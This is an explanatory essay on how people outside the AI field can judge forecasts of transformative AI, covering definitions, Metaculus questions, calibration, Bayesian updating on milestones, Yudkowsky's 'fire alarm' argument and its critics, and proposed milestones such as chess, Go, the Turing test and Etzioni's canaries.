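# Judging progress toward transformative AI from outside the field

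## What is being forecast and why outsiders find it hard to judge

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish estimates of when it, or something close to it, will arrive. The estimates differ enormously. Some leaders of AI companies expect machines of roughly human ability within a few years, while other informed people expect to wait decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that published forecasts had moved from around mid-century toward the near term in the space of five years. (Their report comes from RAND, a policy research organization. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed and checked the work.)

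Most people who must decide whether to act on these forecasts do not build AI systems. These outsiders, such as a minister planning for schools or an investor planning for retirement, must judge the field without doing its research or seeing its unpublished results.

### What the terms mean

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a term for the kind of AI that his organization, the funder Open Philanthropy, should care about most. His rough definition was AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a system can meet in any of three ways:

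- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky conceded that even this was far from precise. As *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected, his examples still leave it unclear what would count as "comparable to the industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because they have heard so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". Some forecasters use a numerical threshold instead, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

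The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out that the term "transformative AI" refers to a system's effects, while competing terms refer to abilities. A system could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities, and nobody could confirm that it was transformative by examining the system alone.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the best known of the terms that refer to abilities. It most often means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but there are many variants. OpenAI's mission statement refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues describe another approach, which scores AI systems on ten areas of human cognition, such as memory and reasoning. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. More evidence about what a system can do may not settle whether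 it is AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did and argued about whether that counted as AGI.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined it for respondents as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider whether this was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An older definition of HLMI set a lower bar, requiring a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

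An AI is superhuman if it outperforms people, even if only in one narrow area. Chess programs have been superhuman since 1997. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

### How a definition moves a date

The forecasting platform Metaculus collects predictions from anyone who registers. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one, and each specifies what a system must do to qualify.

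*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists four tasks for the weak version. The system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell machine from human. It has to score at least 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of the world. Working from images of the pages, it has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Finally, it has to explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game with less than 100 hours of play.

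The stronger version requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify the machine and may send images and audio. The system must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces these conditions for a prediction market.

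In 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weak version of AGI and 8 November 2030 for the strong one, so someone who quotes the platform's "AGI date" can be off by more than three years by picking the wrong question. The gap also changes. In late October 2025 the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 17 October 2027 for the weak version and June 2033 for the strong one. The strong forecast has since moved about two and a half years earlier, while the weak one has barely moved. Neither list of tasks includes anything about jobs, growth or scientific output, so a system could meet every condition on both without being transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

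Forecasters also differ over which stage they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects productivity, employment or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist may predict AGI by 2030 and an economist no major effect on labor until 2045, and both can be right. No one knows how long the gap will be. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electrification, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

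### Probabilities and calibration

A careful forecast of transformative AI is probabilistic, meaning that it assigns a probability to each of several outcomes instead of naming one year. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky gave more than a 10% chance that something like transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A newspaper might shorten this to "expert expects AI by 2060". That omits the chance of arrival by 2036, which mattered most for anyone deciding whether to prepare early, and the roughly one-in-three chance that it does not arrive this century.

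A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about eighty of every hundred events that a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance will happen. Probabilities mean little without calibration, but calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

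Calibration can only be measured over a long series of forecasts, and transformative AI will arrive once or not at all. If 2036 passes without it, neither a person who gave it a 10% chance nor one who gave it 40% has been proved wrong. Only someone who claimed certainty could be refuted outright. Outsiders therefore rely on forecasters' records on questions that resolve sooner. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Nearer events can still shift the odds on the distant one. The size of the shift depends on their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable they are if one view is true than if its rival is.

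### Why this forecast is unusual

Some forecasts are good even decades ahead. A demographer, for example, can forecast when the world's population will reach 10 billion by extending the trend in yearly counts. *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (Karnofsky, 2021) explains why nobody can do the same for AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. There is no agreed measure of the "transformativeness of AI" that rises every year and could be projected to a date. There is also no stock of similar forecasts to learn from, as there is for elections. And such AI would produce a future so unfamiliar that the present may not feel as though it is heading there.

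AI has not mastered tasks in the order that people do. Computers beat the best human chess players in 1997, yet telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats was still a contest problem in 2013. Karnofsky imagined a more convenient pattern, which he called "polite" behavior. An AI system would pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade exam, then a sixth-grade one, and so on through a PhD, a published paper and work worthy of a Nobel Prize. If these steps had come at regular intervals over decades, anyone could have roughly predicted when the last would come.

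It is also unclear which other order to expect. AI might match the hardest mental feats of insects, then of mice, then of monkeys. It could then look useless for science until shortly before it became good at it. Or it might first do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. I think Karnofsky's comparison with children is a good one because it shows the difficulty without involving machines. An observer who had never seen a person grow up would learn little from an eight-year-old about how close the child was to founding a business.

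Researchers also disagree about how to interpret new results. Karnofsky described one AI researcher calling a result huge and proof of how close powerful AI was, while another called it a minor advance. People who expected transformative AI soon pointed out that systems could already see, read and win at strategy games, and were gaining more abilities, while those who expected it late pointed out that the same systems needed far more data than people do and carried little of what they learned from one setting to another. Both descriptions were accurate. Karnofsky concluded that experts would fiercely dispute the vertical axis of any chart of AI "impressiveness".

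He still hoped that forecasters could track underlying factors, such as the size and cost of AI models, and argue that transformative AI becomes likely once those factors reach a certain level. He compared this to predicting the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020. There were few cases and fewer deaths then, and there was no sign in daily life of the closed schools and overflowing hospitals to come. But case counts were growing exponentially, and some people extrapolated from them and saw the emergency coming. He also gave the example of heating water, which does not bubble at 150° Fahrenheit, though someone who has watched it warm from 70° can predict that it will.

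The reply is effective against anyone who dismisses the forecast because the world still looks normal, but it does less to establish when transformative AI will arrive. People know that water boils at 212°, and they knew roughly how infections turn into hospital admissions, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. Karnofsky was confident that such a point exists because of a separate argument, that brains are common and need no rare materials, so people should eventually be able to reproduce what brains do.

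One of the sequences he imagined has since been measured. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Forecasters can now extrapolate this trend, but they still disagree about which task length would matter.

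### Four difficulties for an outsider

Outsiders cannot check some technical claims even when they are public. In an influential 2020 model, for instance, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when computers will have enough processing power to match a human brain, and derived a date for transformative AI from that. Anyone can follow the arithmetic, but modest changes to the biological estimates move the date by decades, and judging those estimates takes expertise in neuroscience and machine learning. Asking experts has limited value, because people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This suggests some of the disagreement is not technical.

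Other results never become public. Companies keep many of their efficiency improvements secret, and a new capability probably exists inside a laboratory before anyone outside hears of it. The reasoning behind some forecasts is also private. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his view rested on many undocumented conversations, a large share of them with three researchers who were close friends, and that he therefore could not expect to convince his readers.

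Many of the best-informed sources also have money or reputation at stake. One of those three friends, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, which sells AI models. Companies like it supply many of the definitions of AGI, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that the features of a company's best model become entangled with the definition it offers. A contract can also give a company a stake in when AGI is declared. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts press reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could earn $100 billion in profits. According to those reports, declaring AGI would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and many people suspected that this gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early.

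Investment is somewhat stronger evidence than talk, but the firms that spend the most are often the ones with the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm those forecasts. A firm may also spend heavily just because it fears that a rival will build transformative AI first. Skeptics have stakes too. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, argues that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he has proposed his own design to replace them. Having such an interest doesn't make anyone wrong, but outsiders should give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest.

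Finally, the measures go out of date. Leading benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies released major new models, and each briefly led the rankings before the next overtook it. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment by a large group of scientists, had two interim updates in 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly schedule. An outsider reading a careful study of what AI cannot do has to first check which models it tested and when.

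### The evidence that remains

Outsiders still have a good deal to go on, all of it public and most of it open to checking by someone without a stake in the answer:

- milestones that somebody described in advance, clearly enough for people to agree later on whether they have happened
- benchmark scores, and measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete
- discoveries credited to AI that specialists in the subject have verified
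- controlled trials, studies of workplaces, and statistics on employment and productivity
- companies' reports on how much of their own research AI now does, which come from interested parties but cover matters that nobody else can observe
- surveys of AI researchers, who, as Grace and colleagues note, are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and the predictions of people who forecast for a living or for sport
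- the record of earlier forecasts whose dates have already passed

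## When an achievement counts as evidence for a forecast

How much an achievement supports a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, not on how impressive it looks. If believers and skeptics expected it equally, the ratio is 1 and neither side has reason to change its mind.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, meaning three chances of being right for every seven of being wrong. The rule is then a single multiplication:

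odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, which we'll call the "fast" forecast. She is watching two milestones, both with deadlines two years away. Most people expect Milestone A soon in any case. She gives Milestone A a 90% chance of happening on time if the fast forecast is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Milestone B is much harder, and she gives it a 30% chance if the fast forecast is true and a 3% chance if it is false.

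If developers reach Milestone A, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Her odds rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, a probability of about 39%. If they miss it, the likelihood ratio is the chance of a miss if the forecast is true (10%) divided by the chance if it is false (40%), or 0.25. Her probability then falls from 30% to about 10%. The same steps for Milestone B give a ratio of 10 for reaching it and about 0.72 for missing it.

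| | Chance if the fast forecast is true | Chance if it is false | 30% becomes, if reached | 30% becomes, if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Milestone B | 30% | 3% | 81% | 24% |

Missing Milestone A would be strong evidence against the fast forecast, while reaching it would be only weak evidence in favor. The reverse is true of Milestone B, which would nearly prove the forecast if reached but barely count against it if missed. This is a problem for anyone who follows AI through the news, because newspapers report what happened, and a failure to reach Milestone A probably wouldn't make headlines even though it would be more informative than a success.

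The outsider's estimates in the table imply a 69% chance that someone will reach Milestone A (90% of 30%, plus 60% of 70%). If she averages her two possible conclusions, 39% if it is reached and 10% if it is missed, weighted by how likely each is, she gets back to her original 30%. The average always equals the starting estimate, so an honest forecaster who would become more confident on seeing a milestone reached must become less confident on seeing it missed.

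The answers are only as good as the probabilities used to calculate them, which are judgments. The answer for Milestone B depends almost entirely on the 3% estimate, and people are bad at telling 3% from 15%. If the milestone had a 15% chance of being reached in a world where transformative AI is far away, reaching it would raise the forecast from 30% to only 46%.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

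Political scientists make a similar distinction when explaining single events, such as the outbreak of a war, where there is no large sample to analyze. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes a "hoop" test as one that a hypothesis must pass to stay under consideration, though passing it proves little. Passing a "smoking gun" test confirms the hypothesis, while failing it weakens the hypothesis only somewhat.

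Collier's examples come from a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer dies from a blow to the head. One suspect owned a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon. This kept him under suspicion, but many innocent people own such sticks. The smoking gun was the curried mutton in which someone hid opium to drug the stable boy, because only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night.

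Milestone A is a mild hoop test and Milestone B a mild smoking gun. They are mild because hardly any AI milestone is strictly necessary for a fast forecast or strictly sufficient to prove one. Collier added a note in 2019 saying that later Bayesian work treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. He calls clues that shift opinion only slightly "straws in the wind", and tests that confirm one hypothesis and eliminate all others "doubly decisive". Single tests that are doubly decisive are rare in social science.

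The same clue can fall into different categories depending on how unusual it is. Police found an odd surgical knife on the dead trainer. If such knives are extremely unusual, it shows that he meant to injure the horse, but if they are only a little unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Disputes about AI achievements often have this form. Both sides accept what the system did but disagree about how surprising the achievement would be if transformative AI were decades away. Recognizing this lets them argue about that probability instead of whether the achievement was "real".

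### When nothing happens

Years that pass without transformative AI are also evidence about when it will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that it arrives in the next ten years, spread evenly at 5% a year, and a 50% chance that it comes later or never. Three years then pass without it. The chance of this was 70% if transformative AI was going to arrive within the decade, and 100% otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.7, so even odds become 0.7 to 1. The forecaster should now give about a 41% chance that it arrives in the remaining seven years.

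Over the same three years, however, the chance of arrival in the next year rises from 5% to nearly 6%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) described the same effect in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using the example of a person looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers. After the person finds four drawers empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

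In another example, a geneticist expected his dean to phone between ten and eleven one morning. As time passed, he grew more doubtful that the dean would call at all, but also more nervous about putting the next bottle of flies to sleep, since they would wake up and escape if the phone rang while he was examining them. He was right to feel both, because the chance of a call in the next few minutes can rise even as the chance of any call falls. A forecaster can likewise become less confident that transformative AI will arrive this decade and still think it more likely to arrive next year than in any year so far.

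If three years pass without the predicted event, how far a forecast of "50% within ten years" should fall depends on how the forecaster had spread the probability over the decade. Someone who had put 6 of the 50 percentage points on the first three years should drop to 47%, and someone who had put 30 there should drop to 29%. A forecast that gives only the 50% total therefore can't be checked until the decade is over.

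A forecaster can give the same expected wait year after year without contradiction, although people often mock such forecasts. If the chance of arrival were 5% every year, the average wait would be 20 years today and still 20 years after a decade without arrival, just as earlier rolls of a die don't affect the next one. But the forecaster shouldn't stay certain of the 5%. A decade without arrival has a 60% chance of happening if the true figure is 5% a year and a 90% chance if it is 1%, so the forecaster should shift some belief toward the lower figure.

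### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying in a new likelihood ratio each time developers reach a milestone can overstate the evidence. Suppose Milestone C, like B, would have a ratio of 10 if it happened by itself. If developers reach B and then C, multiplying the odds by 10 twice would raise the outsider's probability from 30% to 98%.

But the technique behind Milestone B might also provide most of what Milestone C requires. In that case, once B has happened, C might have a 95% chance of following if the fast forecast is true and 90% if it is false. The ratio for C is only about 1.06, so C raises her probability for the fast forecast from 81% to 82%. She should ask how probable each new milestone was given everything she already knew.

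One new AI model can improve on a dozen tests at once, so those results may be closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. Missed milestones can also share a cause. If a chip shortage delays five projects, their missed milestones are mostly evidence of the shortage.

Weak clues can add up when they are independent. Holmes concluded that the horse had kicked its trainer to death. Once he had ruled out the human suspects, most of his evidence consisted of weak clues: a bill for a dress the trainer's wife knew nothing about, the knife, a candle and matches, and the savagery of the blow. Four independent clues with a likelihood ratio of only 2 each would raise a 30% suspicion to 87%.

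### Moved goalposts

AI enthusiasts have long complained that people stop calling something AI as soon as a computer can do it. They see this "AI effect" as unfairly changing the standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, partly defended the skeptics in a 2017 essay. He argued that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, often because there was a shortcut.

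Yudkowsky's main example is chess. Some people once thought that a world-champion program would need real progress toward AGI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that a computer could play superb chess using methods that were of little use for anything else. They had put the chance of this happening without real progress toward AGI at something like 3%, when it should have been much higher. Yudkowsky judged AlphaGo, the program that later mastered Go, to be stronger evidence, because DeepMind had built it from more general techniques.

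It can be right to downgrade a milestone after somebody reaches it, but it is also convenient. A skeptic can always decide afterwards that the feat was easy. After a missed milestone, an enthusiast can decide that nobody serious had expected it yet, or can call some other feat that was on nobody's list the important one. Hindsight helps both of them, because whatever happened soon comes to feel inevitable.

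This is why forecasters should write down their probabilities before the result comes in. They can still revise them afterward, but everyone can see the change and ask for a reason. The best reason is usually new information about how the system achieved the result, and a careful forecaster can specify that in the milestone beforehand. For example, "a program made only for chess beats the champion" and "a program that has also learned many other things beats the champion" should get different probabilities.

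Few people volunteer such numbers. Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them hesitantly answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named a test of common sense on which the best systems scored 50% to 60%, and predicted that none would reach 80% to 90%. Within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%. That didn't refute the prediction, but the prediction was specific enough to check.

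### The argument that no alarm will sound

In his essay, Yudkowsky mainly argued that people who intend to act once AGI is clearly near will never get the signal they are waiting for. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke poured into the room. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Five of eight groups of three ordinary students never reported it, even when it made them cough. If each student had kept an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one person in a group of three would have done so over 98% of the time.

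Yudkowsky argued that fear of embarrassment keeps people from reacting to signs of danger. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm and sees the others acting calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people can leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected many signs of approaching AGI, but no equivalent of a fire alarm that would let people act on them without embarrassment.

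Latané and Darley leaned toward a slightly different explanation, that people fail to see something as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. If so, the students were double counting. Each treated the others' calm as two more independent opinions that there was no fire, when the others had also based their opinions on the calm around them.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting no alarm. Scientists tend to say that a technology is decades away when they can't see how to build it, and they may say this whether it is fifty years away or two. So "I don't see how to do it" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so a researcher with average knowledge may still see many unsolved problems when the leading team has only one left. And researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now. He guessed that one graduate student could do in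 a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

So far, his prediction about agreement has held up. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI systems have since met indicators that people once proposed, but people did not generally conclude that AGI was imminent. The release of ChatGPT came closest to an alarm. It made the public much more aware of what AI could do, and attention to AI safety increased afterwards.

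### Evidence without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021) doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky thinks. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real alarm rings. A person who is alone gets up to investigate, but people surrounded by actors stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do, and leave readily when a person in a safety vest tells them to.

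She thinks concern usually builds gradually. Someone says they smell something, someone else sniffs the air, and a third person goes to look. She thinks worries about the ozone layer and genetic engineering grew this way, from a few people and ambiguous evidence, though her history is a quick sketch, not a systematic study. Skeptoid gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the 1968 result. Researchers who studied video of real public fights found that bystanders usually stepped in, and that someone was more likely to help when more people were present. But a fight is much less ambiguous than smoke, and AI seems closer to smoke in that respect.

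Yudkowsky's historical cases are more useful than the experiment because they show that what people agree on can differ from what the evidence supports. Wilbur Wright did tell his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He admitted this himself, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes him as adding that he had distrusted himself ever since. The brothers flew in 1903, the same year that a *New York Times* editorial, reprinted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

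Even the Wright brothers' success did not serve as an alarm, because conclusive evidence of powered flight existed for more than four years before people agreed on it. According to the chronology of the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *Scientific American* announced only in May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" about the brothers' claims.

Nuclear energy is the better case for an outsider to study. Yudkowsky says that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure probably comes from a conversation with the physicist Isidor Rabi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it. Fermi called the idea a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Three years later Fermi built the first reactor. One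 outcome doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate, and a 10% chance was high enough to justify finding out more.

At the end of January 1939, weeks after the discovery of fission, the physicist Leo Szilard visited a colleague, who later described the visit for Web of Stories. Szilard explained that everything depended on whether a splitting uranium nucleus gave off more than one neutron. If it gave off two, these could split two more nuclei, then four, and after twenty steps a million. Nobody yet knew whether it gave off more than one, but there was a clear way to find out.

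The release of extra neutrons was a hoop test that Szilard had specified before the result, since a chain reaction was impossible without them. Physicists then found that fission usually released two neutrons, and, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, the question became whether a chain reaction would work in uranium and in which form of it. Someone who started from Fermi's 10% and thought extra neutrons had an even chance of turning up even if a chain reaction was impossible would have raised their estimate to about 18% after the finding. By 1940, a self-sustaining reaction was a strong possibility, according to Argonne National Laboratory's history of Fermi's work, but most of the world heard about it from the headlines on Hiroshima.

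Ernest Rutherford's 1933 remark that atomic energy was "moonshine" is a weaker example than it looks. Yudkowsky uses it to show how scientists mistake present difficulty for future difficulty, but Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that Rutherford stressed he was speaking of the means and knowledge of the time. Without that qualification, his description of the situation in 1933 becomes a forecast.

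All these examples are also limited because Yudkowsky chose technologies that arrived soon after somebody eminent had dismissed them. To judge how reliable an expert's "decades away" is, we would also need to count the times when it really was decades, and he gives no such count. He did concede that people who said this about flight had once been right.

History supports his claim that no sign of AGI will win general agreement in time. But his further claim, that people outside the leading project can hardly ever forecast such a development more than a year or two ahead, doesn't follow. Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, would raise an outsider's probability from 30% to 76%, even though experts could dispute every one of them. The main danger for outsiders is that the decisive results stay secret, or that the five results aren't independent because they are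 all reports of the same one.

People can also make their own alarms. Grace points out that people designed fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. Someone who says "I'm not worried about this smoke, but if the alarm goes off I'll leave" has made the decision while it was still easy. An outsider can do the same with Milestone B by writing down the deadline, the two probabilities, and what she will do differently if the milestone is reached.

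## Milestones proposed as signs of transformative AI

People have proposed milestones for advanced AI since the first computers. Most of the early ones were single feats, such as beating the world chess champion. Researchers later looked for systematic ways to find the achievements that matter most. Some now define milestones by how much work would still get done if people stopped working.

### Single feats

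Chess was one of the first milestones proposed. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people looked to Go, a board game with far more possible positions. George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that summer that a computer beating a human Go champion would show that AI was beginning to match human intelligence.

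In 1950, Alan Turing proposed the test now named after him. He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, because he found "thinking" too hard to define.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought these were the wrong signs to watch for. In a February 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, he proposed four others: AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test. He called them canaries, after the birds whose collapse warned coal miners of bad air. A critic reproduced the article with objections in *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*.

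The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it unlikely that an AI system could win gold by 2025, but said that if one could, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

| Milestone | What people said it would signal | Reached? | What followed |
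|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the chess champion | Newell, Shaw and Simon: access to the core of human intellect | 1997, by Deep Blue | Chess programs kept improving, but their methods were of little use elsewhere |
| Beating a Go champion | Johnson: AI beginning to match human intelligence | 2016, by AlphaGo | DeepMind reused the techniques, with a lot of human work for each new task |
| Passing the Turing test | Turing: a workable substitute for "thinking". Etzioni: human-level AI is already here | Five-minute versions by 2025; long versions with expert judges remain open | Few people concluded that human-level AI had arrived |
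| Limited Turing tests | Etzioni: a turning point for AI | Yes, by about 2022 | Chatbots came into everyday use |
| Self-driving at human level | Etzioni: a turning point for AI | Disputed; driverless taxis operate in some cities | Slow expansion |
| AI doctors | Etzioni: a turning point for AI | Open; no system does the whole job | – |
| AI that formulates its own learning problems | Etzioni: a turning point for AI | Disputed; AI does part of AI research, under human direction | – |
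| Olympiad gold | Christiano: transformative AI by 2040 is noticeably more likely | July 2025, by OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Attention moved to unsolved research problems |

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* calls chess a proxy. People wanted to know whether a computer could reason, but that was hard to judge, so they substituted a game with a clear winner. Chess has fixed rules and nothing off the board matters, which makes it easy to score but also easy for a program that searches mechanically through possible moves. Exams have the same weakness. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023 even though it lacked the memory and reliability that practicing law requires.

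Etzioni raised a different objection to Go in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He called AlphaGo's win "a human victory" because people at DeepMind had framed the problem and designed the solution. He also recalled the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark of formal logic. Some people thought then that human-level intelligence must be close, and Etzioni thought the excitement about GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, was the same mistake. His comparison looks weaker now, because one of his own canaries was a machine that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. A little over two years later, people were having such conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on a successor to GPT-3.

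The philosopher John Etchemendy, who was interviewing Etzioni, doubted that the Turing test showed much. He said the programs that did well on it were designed to mislead the judge, for example by changing the subject when they had no sensible answer. Etzioni agreed that the test as people usually run it measures gullibility. In a serious test, he would first give the machine the whole SAT, including the essays, and then chat with it about films and the weather. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in 2025, judges who talked to a person and GPT-4.5 at the same time picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

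### Whether the canaries leave enough time

Etzioni proposed his milestones, which he called canaries, so that a speculative argument could be tested against evidence. He thought that reaching them would mean AI was much closer than people believed, and that otherwise the danger was still decades or even centuries away. He added that after a milestone was reached there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

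In the forum reply, the critic accepted most of Etzioni's canaries but disputed the claim that they would leave enough time to prepare. The critic argued that a system able to do all of a doctor's work must combine many different skills, so human-level AI would probably follow soon after, while preparing for it might take many years. The critic compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic has started, on the grounds that every pandemic begins with one.

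Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, argued in Etzioni's favor that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors could be put into general use. Those solutions might or might not work for much more capable systems. Still, a slow canary that forces people to do safety work along the way is more useful than one that only gives a warning.

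AI was already making progress on the first of Etzioni's milestones to be met when he wrote. He had told Amazon's Alexa that a trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa could not tell what "it" referred to. Researchers call such puzzles Winograd schemas. A commenter on the forum reply pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2 had recently raised the best score by a language model on these puzzles from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people.

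The self-driving canary is harder to judge. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an *Asterisk* magazine interview with Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee said that Waymo basically has working self-driving technology but will need years to expand until most taxis are driverless. Etzioni required "human-level driving" but gave no test for it, so people can reasonably disagree about whether this milestone has been met. He also didn't say how many of the four milestones must be met before anyone should worry. He presented the list as an illustration, and it's a reasonable one, but an outsider in 2026 can't calculate anything from it.

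Christiano's statement about the Olympiad is much easier to use. Moving from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold, which most forecasters had thought unlikely so soon. A ratio of 2 is modest for a result that amazed many mathematicians, but Christiano chose it before he knew the outcome, so nobody could accuse him of playing down the achievement afterwards.

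### Finding the milestones that others depend on

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) turned Etzioni's metaphor into a method. Cremer and Whittlestone objected that surveys asking experts for dates don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They proposed mapping how achievements depend on one another, then watching for the ones that would make the most others possible.

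Interviews are the first step in choosing the milestones. The interviewer asks machine learning researchers what limits the methods they use every day, or asks psychologists which human abilities machines seem to lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. The interviewer doesn't ask the researchers to name milestones on the way to human-level AI, since nobody is an expert in that.

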